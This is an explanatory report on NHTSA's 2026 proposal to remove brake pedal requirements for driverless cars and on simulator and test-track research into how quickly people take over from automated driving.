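Since 1995, a US brake standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135, has required a foot pedal for a car's main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. On 26 June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, proposed to apply these requirements only to vehicles with manual driving controls. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* describes the pedal as unnecessary in a vehicle that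 a human will never drive. NHTSA (2019) had already used the brake standard as its first example of a rule that is a barrier to such vehicles.

The proposal was made partly because the old rule was written for cars with a driver, and partly because a pedal could be dangerous in a car full of passengers. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* quotes NHTSA's concern about "intentional or unintentional misuse by a vehicle passenger". A passenger might rest a foot on the pedal by accident, or stamp on it as a joke or in a panic, and override a system that was driving well.

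NHTSA expects passengers to have some way of telling the vehicle to stop, and it told Jalopnik that the method would probably vary by manufacturer. But it does not propose to require one. The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* reports a footnote in which the agency takes no position for now on how a passenger should direct the vehicle to stop or how the vehicle should respond. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, NHTSA plans to address this through its authority over safety defects in the near term and through performance standards for automated driving later.

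NHTSA's defect powers are a weak substitute for a rule on passenger stops. The agency can investigate a car and oversee a recall once something looks wrong, but without a standard it is hard to tell what would count as wrong. If one company's car stops within five seconds of a request and another's drives on for two minutes, NHTSA would have to argue from general principles that the second is defective.

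### What the new brake test would measure

In vehicles without pedals, on-board systems would have to apply the brakes, so a maker could not build a car that brakes only on a signal from outside. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance as other cars. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that distance is measured from where physical force is applied to the pedal or, in a car without one, from where the system transmits its electronic braking command.

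This is a fair equivalent for testing the brakes, but it leaves out what matters most to the passenger, the delay between asking the car to stop and the start of braking. In a car with a pedal, the test starts when the driver decides to brake, whereas in a car without one, the passenger's request goes to the ADS, which decides when and where to brake, and the test distance begins only then. If the car took 20 seconds to act on a request at 50 km/h, it would travel 278 m before the test started, and it could still pass.

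Sidley notes that NHTSA itself limits the proposal to whether the brakes work, excluding whether the system applies them appropriately in a given situation.

The proposal would also require the brake warning light in a car without manual controls to be visible from every designated seat. Some companies had argued that only the ADS needs the information. NHTSA tentatively disagreed, reasoning that passengers need to know about a brake fault to decide whether and how to use the vehicle. It has also asked whether alerts in the car or in an app would work better.

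A warning like this is useful before the trip starts, because the passenger can get out and find another car. If the light comes on at 60 km/h, she can only use whatever stop command the maker provides, which presumably relies on the brakes the warning is about.

Passengers would also have no hand-operated parking brake. According to Crowell & Moring, the present standard requires a friction-type parking brake because an older rule was based on the assumption that it might have to serve as an emergency brake if the main brake failed. NHTSA considers this outdated. The parking brake would still have to hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20 per cent slope and stay engaged by purely mechanical means.

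### When a stop button becomes a driving control

Everything in the proposal depends on whether a vehicle has "manually operated driving controls". These are controls that an occupant uses for real-time, sustained manipulation of the vehicle's direction, speed or both, and that are positioned so that an occupant can use them, whether or not anyone is doing so. The definition has been in US regulations since 2022, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* (2026), a related proposal about gear displays, repeats it.

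A button that tells the car to stop probably doesn't meet this definition, since a single press is not sustained manipulation. A brake pedal that responds to how hard the passenger presses it might meet it, because it lets her adjust the speed continuously. If so, a car with such a pedal would be treated as having manual controls, and all the existing requirements would apply to it again. The proposal would therefore give makers a good reason to prefer a button, though it doesn't forbid a passenger brake.

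The Cybercab's joystick, which appears on a screen that passengers can reach, controls the car's steering and speed. NHTSA writes that some automated vehicles may have manual controls "for specialized use", and that any vehicle with such controls must keep meeting all the existing requirements. Read literally, this could mean that the Cybercab needs a brake pedal because it has a joystick. Tesla could reply that an occupant can't use a control that the software has locked. Both readings seem defensible, and NHTSA would do well to clarify this before it finalizes the rule.

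Jalopnik reports that the agency began investigating whether Cybercabs are safe enough for the road as soon as they entered service in Austin. Jalopnik also criticises Tesla for launching them without official safety certification.

### Exemptions while the old rule stands

Until a final rule takes effect, a company generally needs an exemption to sell or commercially run a car without a brake pedal. Thubron writes that exemptions are capped at 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer per year and that NHTSA has spent years on some applications. General Motors cited cost and regulatory uncertainty when it shelved the Origin, a robotaxi that its subsidiary Cruise had planned without traditional controls.

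NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes two kinds of exemption from vehicle safety standards. A general exemption allows commercial use. The applicant must show one of four things, such as that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, and NHTSA must invite public comment. A special exemption covers research, demonstrations and similar purposes. NHTSA granted special exemptions to more than 460 imported automated vehicles from 2016 to 2025, and since April 2025 it has also considered vehicles built in the United States.

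The agency has also made general exemptions more flexible. In the past it seldom attached conditions, and when it did, they stayed the same for the vehicle's life. Since June 2025, it has been able to put the details into an "operational authorization", which it can revise as the system improves or problems appear.

This flexibility is relevant to passenger stops, although NHTSA's notice doesn't connect the two. The law lets the agency grant exemptions on terms it considers appropriate, so it could presumably require a stop control, set a maximum response time, and tighten both after an incident. NHTSA notes that companies may no longer need exemptions if the brake proposal and its companion proposals become final. The agency could then no longer set conditions in advance, unless its performance standards for automated driving were in place by then.

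NHTSA also withdrew another means of oversight, the planned AV STEP programme, on the day it published the brake proposal. Companies that volunteered for the programme would have reported on their operations in return for possible exemptions. According to Crowell & Moring, the agency expected few companies to take part.

### What the commenters asked for

NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for public comments on the brake proposal from 27 July to 26 August at a law firm's request. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in the United States and Canada, commented on the last day. AAMVA (2026) asks NHTSA to keep manual brakes for passengers and first responders to use in emergencies, and to postpone the change until the agency has settled how passenger stops will work.

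Under the proposal, the ADS would control the brakes, while a separate passenger control might signal the vehicle to stop without counting as part of the braking system. AAMVA's most useful point is that there should be concrete requirements for how the two work together. A rule does need to say what happens when a passenger asks for a stop and the ADS has calculated that stopping is dangerous. AAMVA wants manual controls to take priority in an emergency, but its comment gives no evidence on how often the person using them would be right.

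The Transportation Trades Department (2026), a federation of American transport unions, asks NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and write enforceable safety standards for automated vehicles first. It says little about passengers, and argues mainly that driverless cars have entered construction zones and obstructed emergency crews. Such incidents are a reason to doubt the system's decisions in general, and so indirectly a reason to want some control that does not depend on the system.

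NHTSA does not appear to have issued a final rule. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (19 November 2026) reports new proposals on tyres and on lights for automated vehicles, but no decision on brakes.

The UN's new rules for automated driving rest on the maker's safety case. They also require the maker to keep monitoring its system after it goes into service, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority that takes this approach could ask a maker to justify how its cars respond to a passenger's request, even if no rule prescribes a particular button.

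### Should a passenger have a brake?

The main argument against a passenger brake is that another vehicle could hit the stopped car from behind. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a freeway lane because its passenger has pressed a button. A driver approaching at 105 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly, at 6 m/s², needs about 115 m to stop. On a straight, empty road, the driver can see the car in time to do so. But if a lorry ahead hides the car and swerves around it at the last moment, leaving a gap of 50 m, the driver will hit it at about 100 km/h.

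Passengers may also see danger where there is none. Waymo warns new customers that its cars brake more suddenly than they may be used to. Someone on a first ride could easily mistake this for a malfunction and reach for the brake. The passenger may be a 13-year-old on a teen account or a drunk man going home from a bar, neither of whom would be allowed to drive. Waymo could reserve the brake for sober licence holders, but that would deny it to many of the people who gain most from a driverless car.

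However, the system can be wrong in ways that a passenger can see. Thubron mentions that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after some had entered construction zones on freeways. Most adults would recognise a row of cones and a closed lane, and they might have several seconds to react. Stopping there is risky, but it is arguably better than driving on among the workers. Passengers are also better placed than the system to notice smoke in the cabin, a door that hasn't closed or a companion who has stopped breathing. In that last case, the right command is probably to go to the nearest hospital.

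A passenger brake helps much less when a collision is only a second or two away. The passenger has to look up, understand the scene and find the control, and by then the system has either braked or failed to. A passenger stop is therefore mainly useful in slower emergencies, where a controlled stop would work nearly as well as slamming on the brakes.

That weakens the case for a pedal, but a button that sends a request to the ADS still has a problem. A passenger will want to stop the car most urgently when the system has failed without detecting the failure. If the same software has to receive her request, evaluate it and find a safe place to stop, that failure may also prevent the stop. A conventional pedal avoids this problem because the brakes respond to her foot regardless of how the ADS assesses the road.

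Whether the passenger uses a button or a pedal, a stop that relies on the ADS can end somewhere safe only if the ADS is working, while one that bypasses it works even when the software has failed but may leave the car in a live lane. One reasonable compromise would be a command that first instructs the ADS to pull over and then, if the car has not begun to do so within a set time, brakes gently to a halt through a separate circuit with the hazard lights on. A regulator could test this by timing the car's response. The design would still produce some bad stops, and the time limit would have to be longer on a freeway than in a town.

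The number of bad stops depends on how passengers behave, but both sides make claims about that behavior mostly without data. As quoted, NHTSA worries about the misuse a pedal "could" lead to, and AAMVA gives no figures for emergencies in which a passenger's brake would have helped. Better evidence would include how often passengers ask for an early stop, how often they do so out of fear, how often the danger was real, and how many of the stops led to a collision or a near miss. Waymo should be able to collect some of this data, because its support staff may call passengers who have the car pull over early and can ask them why.

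## Simulator experiments on takeover

Unlike passengers' stops, drivers' takeovers have been studied for more than two decades, mostly in driving simulators, where researchers can stage emergencies repeatedly. Most published takeover times come from these experiments. Takeover time is measured from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the person's first driving action. Fewer experiments measure how well the person then drives, although that matters more for safety.

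### A typical experiment

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) and *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) both describe experiments in a stationary simulator at Delft University of Technology. They follow a common pattern:

1. The simulated car drives itself while the participant does something else. One such activity is the "n-back" task, in which a person compares each new item in a sequence with the one that came a set number of places earlier.
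2. At a random moment, 30 to 60 seconds into the drive, the car issues a takeover request because of a collision ahead. The obstacle is seven seconds away at the car's current speed, or 194 m at 100 km/h.
3. The participant drops the task, takes over and drives around the obstacle.
4. The researchers record the response and ask how it felt. In the *Adaptive Time Budgets* experiment, participants moved a slider to show whether they would have liked up to ten seconds more or less.

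Each participant does this nine times. The seven seconds are the time budget. That length is common, though researchers have tried budgets from two seconds to a minute.

Researchers agree on when takeover time starts but not on when it ends. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reviewed 71 papers in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*. In 30 of them, researchers measured the time until the driver switched off the automation, and in 25 they measured the time until the first manoeuvre. Some researchers counted a quarter of a degree of steering as a manoeuvre, while others required ten degrees. In the experiment reported in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, drivers pressed a "takeover" button.

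A half-second difference in takeover time between two laboratories may only reflect different measurement rules. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable because the same rule applies to every participant.

### The meta-analysis of 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough synthesis of takeover times. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants and includes 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

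They analysed the data in three ways:

- They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand. This can show cause and effect, but each comparison rests on only 4 to 17 studies.
- They correlated takeover time with 18 features of the experiments across all 520 conditions. This uses much more data, but the features are entangled. For example, drivers who had to choose between braking and steering responded faster than drivers who only had to hold their lane, probably because researchers tend to make the harder situations more urgent.
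- They fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the features together and lets each study have its own baseline.

The table gives the main results. The last column is the change in the model's estimate for a typical urgent takeover, from a baseline of 2.15 seconds.

| Feature | Difference between paired conditions | Difference in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More time before the hazard | +1.35 s | +1.28 s (low instead of high urgency) |
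| A device held in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Not estimated |
| A request with sound | −1.41 s (against a visual request) | −0.51 s |
| A request with vibration | −1.41 s (against a visual request) | −0.35 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | Not estimated |
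| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Not estimated |

The paired results for traffic, closed eyes, sound, vibration and anticipation come from five or fewer studies each, so they are much less certain than the others.

The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so each feature multiplies the time by some factor. For an urgent takeover at Level 3, with an audible request and a visual task, the coefficients add up as follows:

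1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3) − 0.213 (sound) + 0.098 (visual task) − 0.466 (high urgency) = 0.766

In an urgent situation, the estimated time is e^0.766, or 2.15 seconds. A handheld device adds 0.231 to the exponent, which multiplies the time by 1.26, to 2.71 seconds. Traffic multiplies it by a further 1.20, to 3.25 seconds. Without urgency, the baseline is 3.43 seconds, and the same device raises it to 4.32 seconds. In this model, a handheld device therefore adds about 0.6 seconds in an urgent situation and 0.9 seconds in a non-urgent one.

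### People use the time they have

Urgency had a large effect in all three analyses. Takeover time averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent conditions and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare sensibly check the mirrors and adjust their seat first, so a low average takeover time is a poor design target.

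A driver's takeover time can vary with the time available. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues that shows this. When drivers had 3, 7 and 11 seconds to take over, they took 2.07, 2.98 and 3.47 seconds on average. With 15 seconds they took 3.08, so the extra time no longer made them slower.

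### Phones, warnings, practice and age

Handheld devices slowed drivers in all three analyses. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request. Purely auditory or mental tasks had no clear effect on takeover time.

*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a later meta-analysis of 42 papers, also found that tasks that occupy the eyes and mind lengthened takeover time, and that tasks occupying the hands as well lengthened it more. The two meta-analyses probably share some experiments, so their results are not fully independent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not do anything handheld if a takeover might be urgent. The screen rule in Regulation 157 is less strict, since it doesn't apply to the driver's own phone.

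The most important feature of a takeover warning is a sound or vibration, because a driver who is reading can miss a light on the dashboard. More elaborate warnings did little to speed up takeover. Those that indicate where the hazard is, for instance, did not shorten takeover time, although they might help the driver choose the right manoeuvre.

Practice made people about a second faster by their second takeover. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through several conditions, so many of the results come from people with recent practice, who poorly represent a commuter who hasn't taken over in months.

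Age had no consistent effect. Older groups were slower in the correlations, but not in the model or in the six experiments that directly compared age groups, such as people in their twenties and people of about 70. Older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't need to, or by getting less absorbed in the other task. Results still differ between individual experiments. According to Liang and colleagues, Körber and colleagues found no significant age difference, whereas Li and colleagues found that older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61.

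### Quick hands, slow understanding

A driver can have a hand on the wheel within two seconds and still not know what is in the next lane. Liang and colleagues cite two experiments in which the time people needed to get physically ready hardly changed across scenarios, and they suggest this part of the response is largely reflex. Working out what to do takes longer, and the time it takes varies more.

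In an experiment by Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (*Highly automated driving*, 2025), whether drivers crashed depended on this difference. Participants aged 20 to 60 read a scrolling text for about six minutes while a simulated Level 3 car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle ahead moved to the left lane, revealing a stationary car eight seconds away, and the car issued a takeover request. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, so the driver could merge between them, let both pass, or brake to a halt.

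Of the 113 people whose results the researchers analysed, 50 crashed, mostly into the first of the two fast cars.

Eight seconds was enough time to avoid the obstacle by braking alone. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 110 km/h stops in 78 m, and the obstacle was 244 m away, so a driver could have waited more than five seconds before braking and still stopped in time. But the first fast car entered the blind spot three seconds after the request, so a driver who took the wheel after two seconds and checked the mirror after four would no longer have seen it. Of the 63 drivers who avoided a crash, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass.

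After the drive, participants marked on a diagram which vehicles they remembered and how fast each was going. Those who had avoided a crash did better, which fits the explanation that the others had not understood the situation. However, participants filled in the diagram knowing how the drive had ended, and a collision may have changed what they remembered, which slightly weakens the evidence.

Schnebelen and colleagues also gave all participants cognitive tests. Their best model predicted the outcome correctly for 71% of participants, using measures that included memory for positions, skill at tracking a moving target, and annual mileage. Predicting success for everyone would have been right 56% of the time, so the gain was modest. Oddly, people who were better at suppressing distractions and impulses crashed more. The researchers suggest that these people may have concentrated so well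 on the text that they found it hard to switch away from it.

The 44% crash rate is weak evidence of how often a Level 3 car would crash on a road, because the scenario was unusually hard. The researchers adapted it from an earlier experiment because it had split participants fairly evenly, which is useful for studying individual differences.

### Collisions and steering in other experiments

Crash rates vary widely between experiments. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 papers. All of them reported takeover times, but only eight gave crash data. Four of those recorded no crashes, and in the other four the rate ranged from 0 to 60%, depending on the time budget, the non-driving task and where the drivers were looking.

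Drivers' attention before a takeover request seems to matter a lot. In an experiment described by Soares and colleagues, Zeeb and colleagues classed drivers as high-risk or low-risk based on how they watched the road. High-risk drivers crashed in 45.0% of cases, compared with 15.2% for low-risk drivers. Wan and Wu found that the probability of a crash levelled off near zero once drivers had more than ten seconds to take over.

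Drivers who avoid a collision may still drive badly for a while. Wandtner and colleagues found that people who had been doing another task wandered more within their lane and left it more often. In an experiment by Louw and colleagues, distracted drivers made 70% of the lane departures, and more departures happened on curves than on straight roads. In an experiment cited by Cao and colleagues, drivers with less time to take over braked harder, and Zhang and colleagues mention several experiments in which drivers responded quickly but dangerously. A very short takeover time can therefore be a sign of panic.

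Researchers know much less about how long drivers take to regain steady control. Studies usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first action, and only three of the 71 papers that Cao and colleagues reviewed timed a lane change to its end. A driver who brakes after two seconds and then weaves for half a minute therefore has the same takeover time as one who brakes after two seconds and then drives smoothly.

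### Drowsy drivers, and drivers woken from sleep

Level 3 users are not supposed to sleep, but some probably will during a long stretch with nothing to do. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a takeover request wakes a sleeping user. They asked 24 people to sleep no more than four hours the night before, and put them in a simulator in the evening with the seat reclined. In three drives the participants could sleep for 20, 40 or 60 minutes. In a fourth they stayed awake and listened to a podcast. The request raised the backrest and gave them 30 seconds to press a button, after which the car would stop.

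Takeover took 16.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4. The average includes many drives in which the person was awake when the request came, so it isn't the time a sleeping person needs. It is also not closely comparable to the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis, because the road was straight and empty and a voice had just told the participants that they had half a minute. Even this average is longer than the ten-second minimum wait in Regulation 157.

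After waking from the deeper stages of sleep, participants had faster heart rates but also more of the slow brain waves typical of sleep. Tomzig and colleagues suspect that this reflects the stress of having to act while still half asleep. Both effects remained clear for the first 30 seconds of manual driving, but neither was statistically significant in the next 30 seconds. The researchers had reported separately that drivers made more errors after waking from deep sleep. They advise against waking people from deep sleep or, failing that, recommend giving them enough time to recover before they drive.

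Banning other activities could make drowsiness worse. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu's group in which a secondary task kept younger drivers awake without harming their takeovers. The same task did not reduce drowsiness in older drivers, and it made their takeovers worse. A manufacturer that wants alert drivers has to keep them from becoming either bored or too absorbed in another task, and the right balance seems to differ from person to person.

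### How much time drivers need

Liang and colleagues split the time budget into the takeover time and a buffer in which the driver can carry out the manoeuvre without rushing. They list eleven experiments whose researchers recommended minimum or adequate budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten that also reported takeover times, the takeover averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds, which suggests a total budget of eight to nine seconds.

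This is a useful rule of thumb, but it averages the researchers' recommendations, which depend on the options they tested. A team that compares only five and seven seconds cannot discover that nine would be better. The criteria also differ, with some teams looking at safety and others at comfort or efficiency. One experiment that favoured 15 seconds contributes a buffer of almost 12 seconds, and without it the average buffer falls to about 5.3 seconds.

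According to Liang and colleagues, takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then get worse again, forming an inverted U. One reason is that a driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm. In the preprint of the same review, Liang and colleagues (2025) called this relationship a hypothesis that researchers still had to validate and quantify, and it still is one. Preferences also differ, and in one experiment older people preferred a 45-second budget to a 15-second one.

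Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive time budget. The car would use signs such as gaze and hand position to predict how long the driver will need, then add a buffer. This could work well for planned events such as a motorway exit, but it helps less with a stationary car round a bend, where the budget is the distance at which the sensors can detect the car, divided by the speed. To give a driver 8.65 seconds at 130 km/h, the automated car would have to recognise the problem from 312 m away.

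### An illustration: who would miss the budget?

A time budget has to accommodate the slowest drivers, and an average takeover time does not directly show how long they take. The share of drivers who need longer than a given time can be estimated from the mean and standard deviation, assuming a shape for the distribution. The calculation below is an illustration, and no experiment has measured these percentages.

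The calculation needs the spread between individual drivers, which Liang and colleagues list for several experiments. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues give with their mean is unsuitable because it describes how much the averages of 520 conditions differ. Three of the experiments that Liang and colleagues list cover a fair range: people watching a video (Yoon and colleagues), young drivers with no other task in medium traffic (Körber and colleagues), and older drivers who were reading (Li and colleagues).

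Takeover times usually have a long tail on the slow side. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has such a tail. For a mean m and standard deviation s, its parameters are:

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln(m) − σ²/2

The share of people who have not acted within a budget B is then 1 − Φ((ln B − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the young drivers, μ is 1.114 and σ is 0.415. With a budget of seven seconds, ln B is 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so 2.3% of these drivers have not acted in time.

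| Drivers | Mean (standard deviation) | No action within 5 s | No action within 7 s | No action within 10 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching a video, light traffic | 1.97 s (0.95 s) | 1.2% | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| Young, no other task, medium traffic | 3.32 s (1.44 s) | 12% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Older, reading, light traffic | 4.33 s (1.84 s) | 29% | 8.3% | 1.2% |

These figures flatter the drivers, because a first action is not yet a stop. Körber and colleagues ran their experiment at 120 km/h with a seven-second budget. Braking to a halt from that speed at 6 m/s² takes 93 m, a distance the car would otherwise cover in 2.8 seconds. A driver who means to stop in lane therefore has to start braking within 4.2 seconds, and by the same calculation 22% of the young drivers would be too late. With a budget of ten seconds, the share would be 1.9%. (Some of them could still steer around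 the obstacle.)

The estimates are also rough because people adjust to the time available. The older readers were in no hurry, so many would presumably have acted sooner with only five seconds. The young drivers might have taken longer with ten. The far end of the tail is the least reliable part because it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. Two distributions that fit twenty participants equally well can differ tenfold on the slowest one in a thousand.

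### What the simulator leaves out

Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to infer the likelihood of a crash or to set a safe time budget. Accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, which are the most likely to be missing from the data. Published average takeover times leave out participants who never respond, because they have no takeover time. Schnebelen and colleagues excluded five people for technical problems or improper takeovers, which included losing control of the car and not responding. If all five had counted as failures, the failure rate would have risen only from 44% to 47%. In an experiment with very few crashes, the same exclusions could remove most of the failures from the data.

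Participants also know that something is going to happen. They have come to a laboratory for a driving study, they have usually practised the takeover, and the request may come within a minute. In an experiment that Soares and colleagues describe, drivers who faced a known limit of the system watched the road more and took over faster than drivers who faced a malfunction. Only seven of the 36 papers they reviewed included takeovers without a request, so the literature covers silent failures much less than alarms.

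Nobody can be hurt in a simulator. This might make people careless, but it could also make them slower to take over than they would be on a road, because they have less reason to hurry. Better equipment does not clearly solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator quality on takeover time, while Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments on basic simulators, where the scenarios were also easier.

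Zhang and colleagues think the direction of the effects may carry over to real roads even if the numbers don't. That seems reasonable for a finding such as slower takeover with a handheld phone, which has a plain physical cause. Applying an absolute figure such as 2.72 seconds to real roads is harder to defend. Expecting a request makes participants faster than ordinary drivers, but the lack of danger may make them slower, and simulator data alone can't show which effect is larger.

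## Studies on test tracks and public roads

Researchers have studied how people take over in real cars using closed test tracks, the cars of ordinary drivers, and the records of companies that employ people to supervise automated cars. On a track, they can stage an emergency, but usually only one per person, because a second would no longer be a surprise. On public roads the traffic is real, but staging a near-collision would be unethical, and genuine ones are rare.

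### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three track experiments that used silent failures to test whether supervising drivers would act without a prompt. The 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable driver-assistance system for 30 minutes. Then the car ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The system gave no warning, and the driver had to avoid the object.

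Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 39%.

These drivers appeared to be supervising the car. Its reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits beforehand. According to *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), the drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, so they realised too late, or not at all, that they had to act. They began steering a second or less before reaching it, if they steered at all. Only drivers with high trust in the system crashed, and requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded.

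This shows a limit of the driver monitoring that Regulation 171 requires, because a gaze check would have passed all 21 drivers. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system needs an active driver.

The 28% comes from a test in which the drivers had just watched the system perform well for half an hour and the obstacle appeared only about three seconds ahead, so it is not an estimate of how often a silent failure causes a crash on the road. A less reliable system might have kept the drivers warier. Many production cars have automatic emergency braking, which might have reacted to the stationary car even if the driver did not.

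### The same obstacle after a takeover request

Pipkorn and colleagues repeated the scenario to test whether a warning would help. Their 48 participants, all Volvo employees who were not involved in developing automated driving, followed a robot-controlled car around a rural test track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary balloon car about three seconds away, or 58 m at 70 km/h.

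The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group drove with adaptive cruise control and did their own steering. The other two groups were in what they believed was a self-driving car and could read or use a phone. A researcher in the back seat was driving it with a second steering wheel and pedals hidden from the participant (a "Wizard of Oz" set-up). The car issued a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before the obstacle, so these participants had at least six seconds to take over before the obstacle came into view.

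| | Adaptive cruise control | Request 9 s ahead | Request 18 s ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Noticed the obstacle before the car ahead moved away | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Average time from request to a hand on the wheel | No request | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Average time from request to switching off the automation | No request | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Average time left before the obstacle when steering began | 2.8 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |
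| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drivers could briefly see the obstacle from the crest of a hill, about 11 seconds before they reached it. Those who received the early request had often taken over by then and were looking at the road. They also slowed down slightly on average, although the paper is inconsistent about how many of them braked before the car ahead moved.

The takeover request probably helped by making it clear who was driving. All but one of the 33 drivers who received a request said they had understood that they needed to act. However, none of the 15 drivers in the cruise-control group crashed either, although they received no warning about the obstacle. If each had faced the 28% crash risk found in the earlier experiment, the chance of all 15 avoiding a crash would have been under 1%. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people who are already steering don't expect the car to steer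 around an obstacle for them. If so, Level 2 systems that steer well pose a specific danger, because they take over a task that would otherwise remind drivers that they are responsible.

The experiment did not include a Level 3 car that failed without requesting a takeover, so it cannot show what someone reading or using a phone would do in that case. The good results apply to a system that detects the need for a takeover and requests one in time.

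### The slowest drivers in the safer group

The absence of crashes among 17 drivers is also weak evidence of a low crash rate, because a true rate of up to about 16% would be compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level.

Three of the 16 drivers with the early request took ten seconds or more to switch off the automation, which required holding two steering-wheel buttons for 0.6 seconds. One was using a phone and a notebook and had both feet up on the seat. The other two failed on their first attempt because they missed the buttons or let go too soon. Pipkorn and colleagues think that these three would probably have responded too late, or even crashed, if they had received the nine-second request. Random assignment happened to put all three in the group with more time.

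A Level 3 car that used Regulation 157's ten-second minimum wait would have begun to stop before some of these drivers had taken over. Ten seconds may therefore not be enough for everyone, which is a good reason for the car to be able to stop by itself.

### Where the track and the simulator disagree

Drivers on the track put a hand on the wheel after 2.7 seconds on average, which is close to typical takeover times in simulators. They then drove better than drivers in some simulator studies. Pipkorn and colleagues compare their results with a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, in which drivers given seven seconds to take over began steering 1.47 seconds later than manual drivers and had accelerations two to three times as high. On the track, drivers with the nine-second request began steering 0.28 seconds later than those with cruise control, and their peak accelerations were only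 about 1.2 times as high.

Realism may explain some of this difference, but the timing of the request probably explains more. In most simulator experiments, the request comes when the hazard appears, so the driver has to put down the phone, find the wheel and avoid a collision all at once. On the track, all participants had switched off the automation shortly before the obstacle came into view.

The track results also qualify the finding that drivers take longer to take over when they have more warning. A review of simulator experiments by McDonald and colleagues implies that nine more seconds of warning should lengthen takeover by 2.43 seconds. On the track the estimate was 0.58 seconds, with a 95% interval from −0.63 to 1.8. The difference may arise because drivers on the track took over by pressing a button. When steering or braking ends the automation, a driver can wait until the hazard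 is close, then take over and avoid it in one movement, but a driver who has to press a separate button has no reason to wait.

Drivers used the extra time the early request gave them. They took 9.3 seconds to settle their eyes on the road and keep them there, compared with 5.7 seconds with the late request. Most looked at the dashboard first, presumably to read the request. With the late request, many were still glancing away around the time the car ahead changed lanes. A carmaker might reduce these glances by putting the message near the driver's view of the road or relying more on speech.

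### Takeovers in real traffic

An experiment on a public road can include other traffic but not a planned emergency. One of the five studies in Pipkorn's (2021) overview took place on public roads, where drivers received repeated takeover requests but faced no staged conflict. The overview's track studies include the obstacle scenario and a drive through roadworks after 4 or 14 minutes of automation. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues describe the roadworks experiment, which had 17 participants, in *Automation Aftereffects*. They ran it because simulator studies had suggested that people drive worse after longer periods of automation.

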